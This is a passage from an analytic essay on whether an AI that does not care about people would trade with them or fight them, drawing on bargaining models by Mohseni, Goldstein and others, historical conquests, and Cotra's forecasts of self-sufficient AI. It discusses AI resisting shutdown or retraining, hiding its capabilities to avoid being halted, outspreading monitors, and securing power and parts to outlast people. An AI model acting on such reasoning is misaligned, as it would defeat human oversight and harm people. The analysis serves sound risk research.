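"Attack" here includes humans shutting the system down or retraining it. A side that attacks gets 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

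A right not to be deleted, like the one Sekatskaya proposes, could keep the peace, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose such rights shift 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys them. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting the AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey and people would still need more than 3,000, so there would not be enough for both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would honor the right, because they lose whatever it gains.

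Contracts let both sides gain from trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. If neither side could enforce the deal, each would do best to take what the other provided and give nothing back. A court removes that temptation by making the side that cheats pay damages. Courts can enforce a very large number of small agreements, but not an agreement never to go to war, because the winner might destroy the courts. The AI would also need the right to own property, or someone could take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it. It would then have something to lose, so fines and other sanctions could start to deter it.

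In the model, each successful exchange gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein do not discount later payoffs. They say that doing so would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. For an endless series to be worth 5,000, the discount can be at most 0.06 per cent per exchange. With one exchange a day, this allows the AI to discount the future by about 20 per cent a year, so the condition is not very demanding. With one exchange a year, almost any impatience would make attack the better choice.

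Contract rights also don't remove the violent equilibrium. If an AI expects people to attack, it still gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trying to trade. So peace requires each side to expect the other to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can encourage this expectation among humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That supports the general idea, but the people in the trial were going to need their neighbours' cooperation for a long time, which may not be true of a powerful AI.

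Salib and Goldstein exclude from their proposal any system powerful enough to reliably overpower humanity. Such systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and might risk nothing by attacking. They add that a superintelligence would not necessarily be this powerful, since comparative advantage might keep people useful to it for a long time. Soares's third claim, however, is partly about systems that could reliably overpower humanity.

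### Poor information and promises that cannot bind

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war to explain why two sides can fight even when both prefer peace. In the model, two sides are dividing resources worth 1. War would destroy a fraction *d* of them and give the rest to the winner. If one side wins with probability *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6.

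Poor information can make such a division impossible to find. If each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks AI systems and people would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances. Scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and neither side could learn from earlier wars of the same kind. People may refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. The danger comes when each side is too optimistic about its own chances. Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because two sides that are equally unsure may still agree on the odds.

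Peace can also fail when both sides know the odds, because a promise may not bind the side that is getting stronger. Suppose people would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but AI systems are improving so fast that next year the probability will be 0.1. Each year's resources are worth 1. A war destroys a fifth of them, and whoever wins this year keeps what is left for both years. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to people. To prevent a war, the AI could give people everything this year, which is worth 1. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it would leave people at most 0.28. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to people, so they attack, though the AI may foresee this and strike first.

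If the AI could bind itself to give people half of everything next year, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to them and they would accept. But nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Some bargains would also change the balance of power, since agreeing to an off-switch would weaken the AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how much they increase, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. Limits would help most against sudden jumps, since rational parties may be able to avoid conflict by bargaining when change is gradual.

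In this case people are the declining side, so they are the ones with a reason to start a preventive war. If they won, it might look more like an early and successful shutdown than a war. Goldstein's argument is therefore a reason to expect conflict, but not necessarily human defeat. It also doesn't cover AI systems that are vastly stronger than people, because bargaining theory explains little about conflicts in which one side is too strong to need to bargain.

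### How much an AI would give up for human help

Thompson's *s* reduces the question of whether an AI needs people to one number. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) examines that question directly. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other. Mohseni asks what would keep people better off than they were before AI if the AI didn't care about them.

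In his model, people get a share *x* of a fixed stock of resources and an AI gets the rest. If people's share is large enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI is fully productive. Otherwise it produces only a fraction *θ* as much from the same resources. This fraction represents the AI's independence. An AI with *θ* = 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with *θ* = 1 loses nothing if they stop working.

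Mohseni writes *x*ₕ for the share of resources that leaves people as well off as they were before AI. People had all the resources then, but they may need less now because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. He measures human welfare as 1 − *e*^(−*mx*), where *x* is people's share of the resources and *m* is the productivity of those resources relative to before AI. (Mohseni calls this multiplier *s*, but *m* is used here because Thompson uses *s* for something else.) Before AI, *m* and *x* were both 1, so welfare was about 0.63. Welfare is the same whenever *m* times *x* equals 1, so if AI makes resources five times as productive, *x*ₕ is 0.2.

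An AI that doesn't care about people can either keep all the resources and produce a fraction *θ* of its full output, or give people a share *x* and produce 1 − *x*. It gains by cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, so it won't give up more than that. People need a share above 0.2 to be better off than before, so exchange alone can suffice only if *θ* is below 0.8. At *θ* = 0.9, the AI would give up at most a tenth of the resources, half of what people need.

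The AI's capability has no effect on this limit. A more capable AI produces more both with human help and without it, and the ratio stays the same. This supports the objection that Soares answered, because an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still pay them well if it needed them.

People have a second source of leverage if they can damage something the AI values. Mohseni writes *γ* for the cost they could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The AI will then accept a human share of up to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. With *x*ₕ = 0.2, the limits look like this:

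| Independence *θ* | Largest human share if *γ* = 0 | Largest human share if *γ* = 0.1 | Can people stay above the pre-AI level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes, in both cases |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Only if *γ* = 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | No |

At *θ* = 1, *γ* has to exceed 0.2. A fixed threat also weakens as the AI becomes more productive. Suppose people could destroy data centres that contribute 50 units to the AI's output. If the AI could produce 200 units in total, *γ* would be 0.25, which is enough. If it could produce 1,000, *γ* would be only 0.05. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on threats alone as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

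These limits are the most the AI would be willing to give, and a strong bargainer may give much less. With enough bargaining power, an AI will leave people only what they could get if talks broke down or what keeps them working, whichever is higher. Either can be less than they had before AI. In one illustration with *x*ₕ = 1/3, exchange could keep people above their old standard until *θ* reaches about 0.67. But the AI's bargaining power grows as *θ* rises, so people fall below that standard at about 0.34, when the AI would still lose roughly two thirds of its output without them. The enslaved miners who were indispensable to their owners were in a similar position.

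### Care, promises and chokepoints

Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this with *α*, the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, while 1 − *α* is the weight it gives to its own goal. Leaving people the share *x*ₕ costs the AI *κx*ₕ of its goal, where *κ* is what it could achieve with all the resources. In return, human welfare rises from zero to its old level of 0.63. For a fully independent AI, this gives a minimum level of care:

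*α* ≥ *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + 0.63)

With *x*ₕ = 0.2, the minimum is about 0.76 when *κ* is 10, 0.97 when it is 100 and 0.997 when it is 1,000. It approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as the AI becomes more capable. This trend matters, but the individual figures mean little because they depend on the units in which Mohseni compares human welfare with paperclips.

This trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, its gain from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people would gain from it. In the simulated cases where the AI had high independence and strong bargaining power and conflict was very damaging to people, the median level of care required was 0.98 with this premise and 0.51 without it.

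The premise also matters for Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that encloses the Sun. If the AI wants paperclips, very slight care for humans would be enough to make it leave a gap for Earth's tiny share of the light only if its interest in more paperclips tails off. An AI that wants paperclips without limit would compare human welfare with the number of paperclips it could make from Earth's sunlight, and that number is the same however many paperclips it already has.

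AI systems that care about people also have to compete with those that don't. If systems that keep more resources grow faster, a version that gives people nothing will outgrow one that gives them a fifth of what it has. Mohseni finds that misaligned versions spread when the penalty they can expect is smaller than the share that aligned versions give away. For example, if a misaligned version loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch at least 40 per cent of them to protect versions that give away a fifth. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With a detection rate of 90 per cent at the start, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than about 56 per cent of the population. Developers can impose the penalty themselves by retiring misaligned versions, but they have to recognise them first.

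Goldstein's problem of promises reappears in a milder form in Mohseni's model, where people can either halt development and keep their present bargain or continue and have to make a new one with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the new bargain to be worse for them, even when some other division would have left both sides better off. In a worked example, people halt needlessly in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about them at all. Raising *α* to 0.8 increases this to 86 per cent, because the present bargain is now better and people have more to lose. Needless halts disappear only once *α* passes about 0.995. A binding promise would also prevent them, but it would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink its enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up such commitments while people can still halt development.

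To use that option well, people need to know how capable the AI is. But if they would halt any highly capable system, every such system that wants to keep running has a reason to appear less capable than it is, even one that cares about people. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore not prove it was misaligned. In the model, tests stop revealing capability when hiding it is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common. This is one way the poor information that worries Goldstein could arise.

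Dependence also helps people only if they control something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere. Suppose an AI needs technicians and can hire from any of several identical groups. Each group will undercut the others until it earns no more than it would have without a deal. No group has any leverage, even though the AI may be unable to do without technicians. To earn more, the technicians would need to bargain together, for example through a union they have all joined. The only supplier of an essential chip would also have leverage.

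Competition among AI systems has the opposite effect, because they have to bid for human help. But they will never bid more than 1 − *θ*, so competition can't help people whom none of them needs. A chokepoint may also benefit very few people. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5 per cent of people who control the computing supply stay above their old standard without any care from the AI until *θ* exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs a level of care, *α*, of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority bargains from a weaker position and loses more in a conflict. If the majority had the elite's bargaining power and conflict costs, it would need no care at *θ* = 0.5 either.

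### Mohseni's assumptions and answers to objections

Mohseni proves that exchange fails if the AI becomes independent enough of people and they can't do it enough harm. He assumes, rather than proves, that both conditions will be met. His argument requires the AI's independence to grow with its capability, and the harm people can do to it to shrink relative to what it produces. He also assumes that the AI's bargaining power will grow and that conflict will become more harmful to people. He accepts that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the AI might never stop depending on people.

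One objection to Mohseni's argument is that some very unequal partners in biology have stayed together, such as cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni replies that such relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. People might survive as domesticated animals have, on the stronger partner's terms, but supporters of mutualism hope to avoid this.

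Economic growth could mean that supporting people takes only a very small share of resources, and Mohseni agrees that this would reduce how much an AI must care about them. If AI raised the productivity of resources in human hands as fast as its own capability, the required *α* would level off below 1. But he doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. And an AI that doesn't care about people at all has no reason to give up even a few resources for them.

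An independent AI might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that they would then be no worse off than before, even though the mutualism had ended. They lose only if the AI has a use for something they have. It could then outbid them for land and energy without needing to attack them. People in the earlier repair example could lose their food in the same way.

Hanson and Barnett would answer that the law protects people. Mohseni replies that the right to trade protects people only while trade with them is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that its value falls to zero as dependence ends. If laws still bind the AI after that, either another AI is enforcing them or something within the AI makes it obey, and in his view both are forms of alignment. This is a fair reply to the view that law makes alignment unnecessary. It is weaker against Barnett's claim that AI systems would enforce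 property rights for their own protection, because they can maintain a general rule without caring about everyone who benefits from it. Mohseni's model has no such rule, since the AI can stop paying people without making its own property less secure.

### Where the models agree

A patient AI makes the same comparison in Thompson's model and Mohseni's, although Thompson sounds optimistic and Mohseni pessimistic. Suppose an AI and the people it taxes together produce 100 in each period, and the AI takes 40 and leaves them 60. If it would produce only 10 without them, its independence is 0.1, Mohseni's limit on the human share is 0.9, and the AI will accept this split. If it would produce 50 without them, the limit is 0.5, and the AI will not leave them 60 per cent. Thompson's condition gives the same answer in both cases. Thompson and Mohseni differ mainly in what they count as a good result.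 Thompson's test is whether the AI stops short of taking everything, and Mohseni's is whether people are better off than they were before AI, so a heavy tax could pass the first test and fail the second.

In these models, superior strength and bad goals are also not enough to make robbery worthwhile. An AI may refrain from robbing people while they can withhold something it needs or do it enough harm. But none of the models describes lasting trade with an AI that doesn't care about people, needs nothing from them, faces no serious threat from them and wants what they own. Salib and Goldstein leave such systems out, as does Goldstein in his work on war. Thompson's assumption that *T* exceeds *s* also excludes them, and Mohseni shows that they would not trade. To claim that AI must always integrate is therefore to claim that its dependence on people, or their ability to threaten it, will last.

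No model can establish that without the actual values of *θ*, *γ* and *δ*, and the values used in these papers are illustrative. Mohseni ran his model with 16,384 combinations of values. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 per cent of them, and people stayed above their old standard without any care from the AI in 37 per cent. He warns that these figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He recommends monitoring how much AI systems still need from people, as well as how capable the systems are.

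The models also assume that an AI pursues its payoff consistently. A real system might have conflicting goals, misjudge its chances or refuse to steal even when stealing would increase its payoff. The models simplify the human side too, by letting "people" punish, flee or halt development in a single move, as though they had already noticed the problem and agreed on what to do.

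## Historical cases of trading, taxing and taking

In history, unlike in a model, the weaker side has seldom acted as a single group. Bengali bankers and generals helped the English East India Company take over Bengal, and most of the soldiers who captured the Aztec capital for Spain came from Mexico. Defenders of the objection often cite the long growth of trade and law, while their critics cite conquests. The cases below include both kinds, as well as one in which horses were the weaker side.

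### The East India Company in Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600, and for about 150 years it traded in India under other people's rule. The Mughal emperors permitted it to buy cloth and silk, which it paid for mostly in silver. It tried force in 1686 and lost. The emperor Aurangzeb's officials seized its trading posts, a fleet allied to him besieged Bombay, and by 1690 the Company had begged for pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees. In 1717 a later emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duty for 3,000 rupees a year.

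Up to this point the story fits the objection well. A foreign organisation that cared about profit obeyed local rulers because trade was profitable and those rulers could punish disobedience. But Mughal power collapsed after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and the Company built up an army to fight the French. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, seized Calcutta after quarrelling with the Company over its fortifications and its abuse of the duty-free passes. Robert Clive recaptured the town and then plotted with the ruler's general, Mir Jafar, and a family of bankers. At Plassey in 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of the larger army out of the fight, and the Company made him ruler afterwards.

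In 1764 the Company defeated an alliance that included the emperor, Shah Alam II. The next year he granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Although it had defeated him, the Company gained control of the province's money through a lawful grant from the sovereign whose permission it had always needed. It then bought much of its cloth with Bengal's own taxes and sent far less silver from London, which in Thompson's model is a switch from buying to taxing.

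The Company still needed Indian weavers, tax officials and soldiers, but this did little to protect them. Estimates of deaths from the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770 range from about one million to ten million. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the Company, reported in 1772 that it had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. A patient ruler would have collected less so that its taxpayers could recover. The Company could expect to last for centuries, but many of its employees had little reason to be patient because they wanted to make a fortune in a few years and go home. An AI system that expects a newer one to replace it would also have little reason to be patient.

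Two groups that the Company could not do without did eventually restrain it. Parliament imposed some supervision in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan. Indians made up more than four fifths of its army, and after many of them mutinied in 1857, the British government took over the Company's territories, which left Indians there still under foreign rule. The soldiers had always had this leverage, but it took a century for enough of them to use it at once.

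This case shows that a long record of obedience is weak evidence about what an organisation will do once nobody can punish it. However, the Company's home country could send ships and men from beyond the emperor's reach. AI systems have no such base, since the data centres they run in are inside the human economy.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took 168 men into the Inca town of Cajamarca and seized the emperor Atahualpa. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue against a model he considers simplistic, in which one party can take over the world only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. Under that model, an AI system would have to start out very powerful or grow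 much faster than the rest of the world.

Kokotajlo adds a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured several of the main Indian Ocean ports in the early sixteenth century. His opponents had fairly similar technology. The Spaniards' horses, steel and guns gave them a bigger advantage, but Kokotajlo doubts that these were enough to win. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, largely because they had done this before. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, while Atahualpa had no reason to expect such a trick.

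On this view, an AI system might advise one human faction in a conflict, help it win, and end up as the real ruler because the faction had come to rely on it. The system would not need miraculous weapons or unlimited powers of persuasion to do this.

Critics reply that disease explains much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had just driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father too, which set off a civil war between his sons. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that the Spaniards would have been heavily outnumbered anyway. If disease kills nine tenths of the people in a state that could raise 500,000 men, an invading force of 500 is still outnumbered by 100 to one. The critics object that a society with so many dead has much less than a tenth of its former strength,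 because nobody knows who is in command. Both arguments overstate the losses before the conquest, since most of the population collapse in Mexico came after Tenochtitlan fell.

Existing wars seem to explain more. The city-state of Tlaxcala had long fought the Aztecs and joined Cortés, as did many of their other enemies and subjects. Allies made up well over nine tenths of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, he survived because Tlaxcala took him in. Other Spaniards also reinforced him. When the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest him, Cortés captured Narváez and recruited most of the men. Pizarro exploited the Inca civil war, and more Spaniards kept arriving.

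These facts make the conquests less surprising, but they do not show that the simplistic model is right. The Spaniards were a small minority of the winning coalition and still ended up ruling the country. The Tlaxcalans joined for their own reasons and kept some privileges under Spanish rule, so they may have thought it was a good bargain. An AI system might also find people who would rather defeat a human rival than keep control of the AI.

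The written record is a weak basis for judging how clever the conquerors were. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish sources recast the conquest as a just war. Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and was writing to the king to excuse himself, which gave him a reason to credit his own judgement. Kokotajlo says his opinion did not change after he read several history books, but historians rely heavily on the same letters and memoirs.

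The conquerors also still needed the people they had conquered, whom they forced to farm, build and mine. The conquests are therefore evidence that a small party can escape punishment and stop paying for labour, but not that it can do without workers. The conquests also took their victims by surprise, which an AI takeover might not do. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, its rulers already knew that Britain had beaten China, and within a few decades the country had rebuilt its army and industry.

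### Villages that made raiders pay first

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies a region where weak communities got stronger visitors to trade with them, with no government to enforce the deals. In the late nineteenth century, caravans of typically 70 or 80 people carried cloth, tobacco, gin and guns inland from the Angolan coast and returned with ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The caravans controlled the supply of firearms, could choose a poorly defended village, and could leave before anyone organised a pursuit. A village could refuse to trade with a caravan that had robbed it, but that would not stop the caravan from robbing it again.

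The villagers kept little in stock and left rubber and wax uncollected in the forest, so a raider would find little worth taking. A caravan that wanted these goods had to pay in advance and then wait, sometimes for years. Villagers usually asked for payment in things they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so that the caravan could not come back and seize them. Once a caravan had paid, it had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them. Thompson based his payment-in-advance model on this study.

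The method worked badly for slaves and livestock, which raiders could take. Leeson argues that communities with much of their wealth in these forms used tribute as a kind of insurance, charging peaceful caravans to cover losses to violent ones. Suppose a village loses 60 in a raid, and one caravan in five comes to raid. The village breaks even if each of the four peaceful caravans pays 15. If half the caravans are raiders, each peaceful one has to pay 60. A patient caravan that can gain 90 by trading or 60 by raiding will pay at most 30 to trade, so the insurance fails when raiders are too common.

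Leeson's evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. They rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, but often mention it in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had replaced them. His explanation predicts this change, although trade may have come to rely on credit for other reasons as well. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009) finds that in West Africa, a different region, lenders mostly dealt within networks of trust or took human pawns, people held as security for a debt.

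Even in Leeson's region, credit did not end violence. When one chief could not repay a trader, the trader seized ten men and ten goats. The violence was worse in the neighbouring Congo Free State, where agents of King Leopold II of Belgium sought the same wild rubber from the 1890s. Instead of paying in advance, they had soldiers hold women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. The villagers in Leeson's study could withhold future work because the caravans moved on, whereas Leopold's men stayed and forced people to work.

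Technicians might likewise demand payment before repairing an AI system's data centre, but they could not protect the data centre itself in this way.

### North Korea and the proceeds of theft

North Korea is largely shut out of lawful finance, and United Nations sanctions ban most of its main exports. It gets much of its foreign currency by stealing. According to Fortune (2026), its hackers took a record $2 billion in digital assets in 2025, including $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They got into Bybit through the laptop of a software developer at another company it relied on. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

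Sanctions help explain this choice, because they reduce what North Korea can earn by trading and leave other countries with fewer penalties to add. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because North Korean diplomats were smuggling drugs and other goods in the 1970s, decades before the United Nations imposed sanctions. Banning AI systems from earning anything lawfully might give them a similar reason to steal.

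The thieves could break into Binance without anyone's consent, but they needed other people to turn the proceeds into something useful. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how they moved the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions, swapping it for coins they could exchange for ordinary currency. The co-founder of the security firm Elliptic thought the process was automated under human oversight and probably not run by an AI agent. Security experts said companies and officials had frozen about $3 billion, nearly half of the total.

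One researcher told Greig that this hacking group usually hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers straight away, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone will freeze the money. If, for illustration, they kept a fifth of the $3.3 billion that was still moving, North Korea would receive $2.64 billion, or about 42 per cent of what it stole. Freezing and laundering therefore make theft less profitable. North Korea then has to find people who will sell it fuel, machinery or weapons parts.

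So the thieves still depended heavily on human markets, but they did not need the approval of human institutions, only some people who would deal with them for a price. If one launderer refused, another could take the business, much like the competing technicians in Mohseni's model, who have no leverage separately. Needing a market therefore restrains a thief only if nearly everyone in it refuses to deal. Several cryptocurrency platforms also said they were too decentralised to block anyone's transactions.

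An AI system with stolen money would face much the same problem, although it might want computing time, which is easier to buy online than fuel. It could also take remote jobs under false names, as North Korean IT workers do at foreign companies. Those workers do real work for real wages, so they look like ordinary employees to the companies that hire them. But North Korea's territory and nuclear weapons protect its hackers from arrest, and an AI system running on rented computers would have no comparable protection.

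### Working horses after the tractor

In the autumn of 1872, influenza spread among horses in North America, and deliveries, streetcars and fire engines stopped in many cities. The economy depended heavily on horses, but they gained nothing from that dependence because they could not ask for anything in return.

Engines replaced horses and mules gradually. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that their number rose from 21.5 million in 1900 to 26.5 million in 1915, although cars and tractors were already on sale. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) explains that early tractors could plough but could not weed between growing crops. A model introduced in 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. Many farmers kept animals for the jobs that tractors still did badly. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a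 tractor also had horses or mules.

| Year | Horses and mules, millions (Kilby) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power (Olmstead and Rhode) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

The number of animals fell by 88 per cent between 1915 and 1960. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right to call this slow adoption, but the slow pace only delayed the decline of horses. An observer in 1915 could have seen that demand for horses had grown alongside engines for fifteen years and wrongly concluded that engines would not replace them.

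Much of the decline came from breeding fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. Slaughter became more important later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that slaughterhouses took 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, but an average of about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958, mainly for pet food.

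Feeding horses also took a lot of land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. The cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. Yudkowsky and Mohseni fear this kind of competition for land, and it required no hostility towards horses.

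Horse numbers later recovered because people enjoyed riding and keeping them. They reached about 9.2 million by 2003, according to the survey Kilby considers most complete. By then horses depended on human affection, which corresponds to care in Mohseni's model, and many fewer were kept for work.

The tractor also replaced people, who fared much better than horses. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that by 1960 it was saving the labour of at least 1.7 million farm workers. People who left farming could move to a city, learn another job and vote for a government that would help them. Horses could do none of this, so their history is a poor guide to how people would respond to AI. But the displaced farm workers found jobs that machines could not yet do, and a superintelligence with capable robots would leave far fewer of those jobs.

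### Missing failures and missing cases

Writers usually choose historical cases because they already know the outcomes. Kokotajlo has a partial defence, since he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third conquest like theirs, and only then found Albuquerque. But he was looking for successes. Narváez, whom Cortés had captured, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. The East India Company's war of 1686 also failed. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would have to count such expeditions, including many that left few records.

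The cases also cannot show what a powerful party does once it needs no human labour. The Company, the conquerors, the caravans and North Korea all relied on human workers, soldiers or customers. American farmers stopped needing horses, but the farmers were human, and horses had never owned property or made contracts. Settler colonies are a somewhat closer comparison, because settlers brought their own labour and often wanted the land more than the work of the people living on it. But the settlers still needed one another, and some of them objected to the killing and dispossession.

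## What AI systems still need people to supply

Full independence, *θ* = 1 in Mohseni's model, has no historical precedent. Whether an AI system could reach it is largely an engineering question. The system would have to replace what people now supply, either with robots that do the same jobs or with new technology that makes those jobs unnecessary.

### From the data centre back to the mine

A trained model is a file of numbers and does nothing until computers run it. Those computers sit in data centres, where technicians replace chips, fans and power supplies as they fail. Other workers fix the pumps and pipes that carry the heat away. The electricity usually comes from a public grid, where operators match supply to demand from minute to minute and crews repair lines after storms. Backup generators typically have enough diesel for one to a few days, and then somebody has to deliver more.

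New chips depend on a long supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Machines already carry silicon wafers around its plants and etch them, but engineers adjust and repair those machines. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and each has more than 100,000 parts. Manufacturers grow the silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of it from mines near one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped work in 2024. Some Australian iron mines use driverless trucks that staff supervise from a city about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still service the trucks at the mine.

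The last column of this table gives rough guesses, not measurements:

| What AI systems need | What people still do | How soon a stoppage would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run the grid, mend lines, deliver fuel | Hours to weeks |
| Cooling and repairs | Replace failed parts, fix pumps and leaks | Days to months |
| New chips | Adjust and repair machines in chip plants | Months for growth, years for survival |
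| Chip-making machines | Build, install and service them | Months to years |
| Ore, quartz and transport | Maintain mines and vehicles, crew ships | Months to years, depending on stocks |

These delays affect how much leverage people have. Grid workers could stop a data centre within days, but a strike at ASML would leave existing chips running. AI systems that wanted to outlast a conflict with people would therefore secure power and spare parts first. Solar panels last for decades, so a small group of systems with panels, batteries, a few robots and a store of chips might keep running for years without the wider economy. The group would still have to learn to make chips before the old ones wore out.

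### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At first, these systems might make room for more copies of themselves by improving their software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build power stations, and later find substitutes for whatever ran short.

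Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. She accepts that current systems plainly lack the necessary abilities.

Cotra's milestone depends both on what AI systems can do and on what people have let them run. If people still operate the power stations, an AI that could operate them is not yet self-sufficient. She expects the gap between capability and adoption to close quickly, because AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate and could buy up suppliers that lag behind. Once the systems were capable enough, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for electricity grids and mines, whose owners have other customers and whose regulators have no particular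 reason to hurry.

In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes degrees of automation by how much output an industry would lose if people could no longer work in it. Farming is heavily mechanised but would still lose 100 per cent. She calls the point where the loss first falls below 100 per cent "adequacy". At "parity", losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner slows the computer down.

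Adequacy corresponds to a *θ* just above 0 and supremacy to a *θ* above 1, but parity does not correspond to any particular value. Suppose an industry makes 100 units a year with people and AI together, but would make 30 without people and 10 without AI. It has passed parity, yet its output would still fall by 70 per cent without people. AI could therefore do the more important part of the work in most industries while people kept considerable leverage.

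Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power. When she wrote, she thought research would probably halt within weeks if it were left to AI agents alone. But she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects production to follow once AI systems have learned physical skills and have enough machines to operate.

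### Cotra and Lee on bodies and know-how

Cotra defended her forecast in Asterisk against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving. He would not be surprised if AI systems were clever enough within a decade, and his doubts are mostly about their physical bodies.

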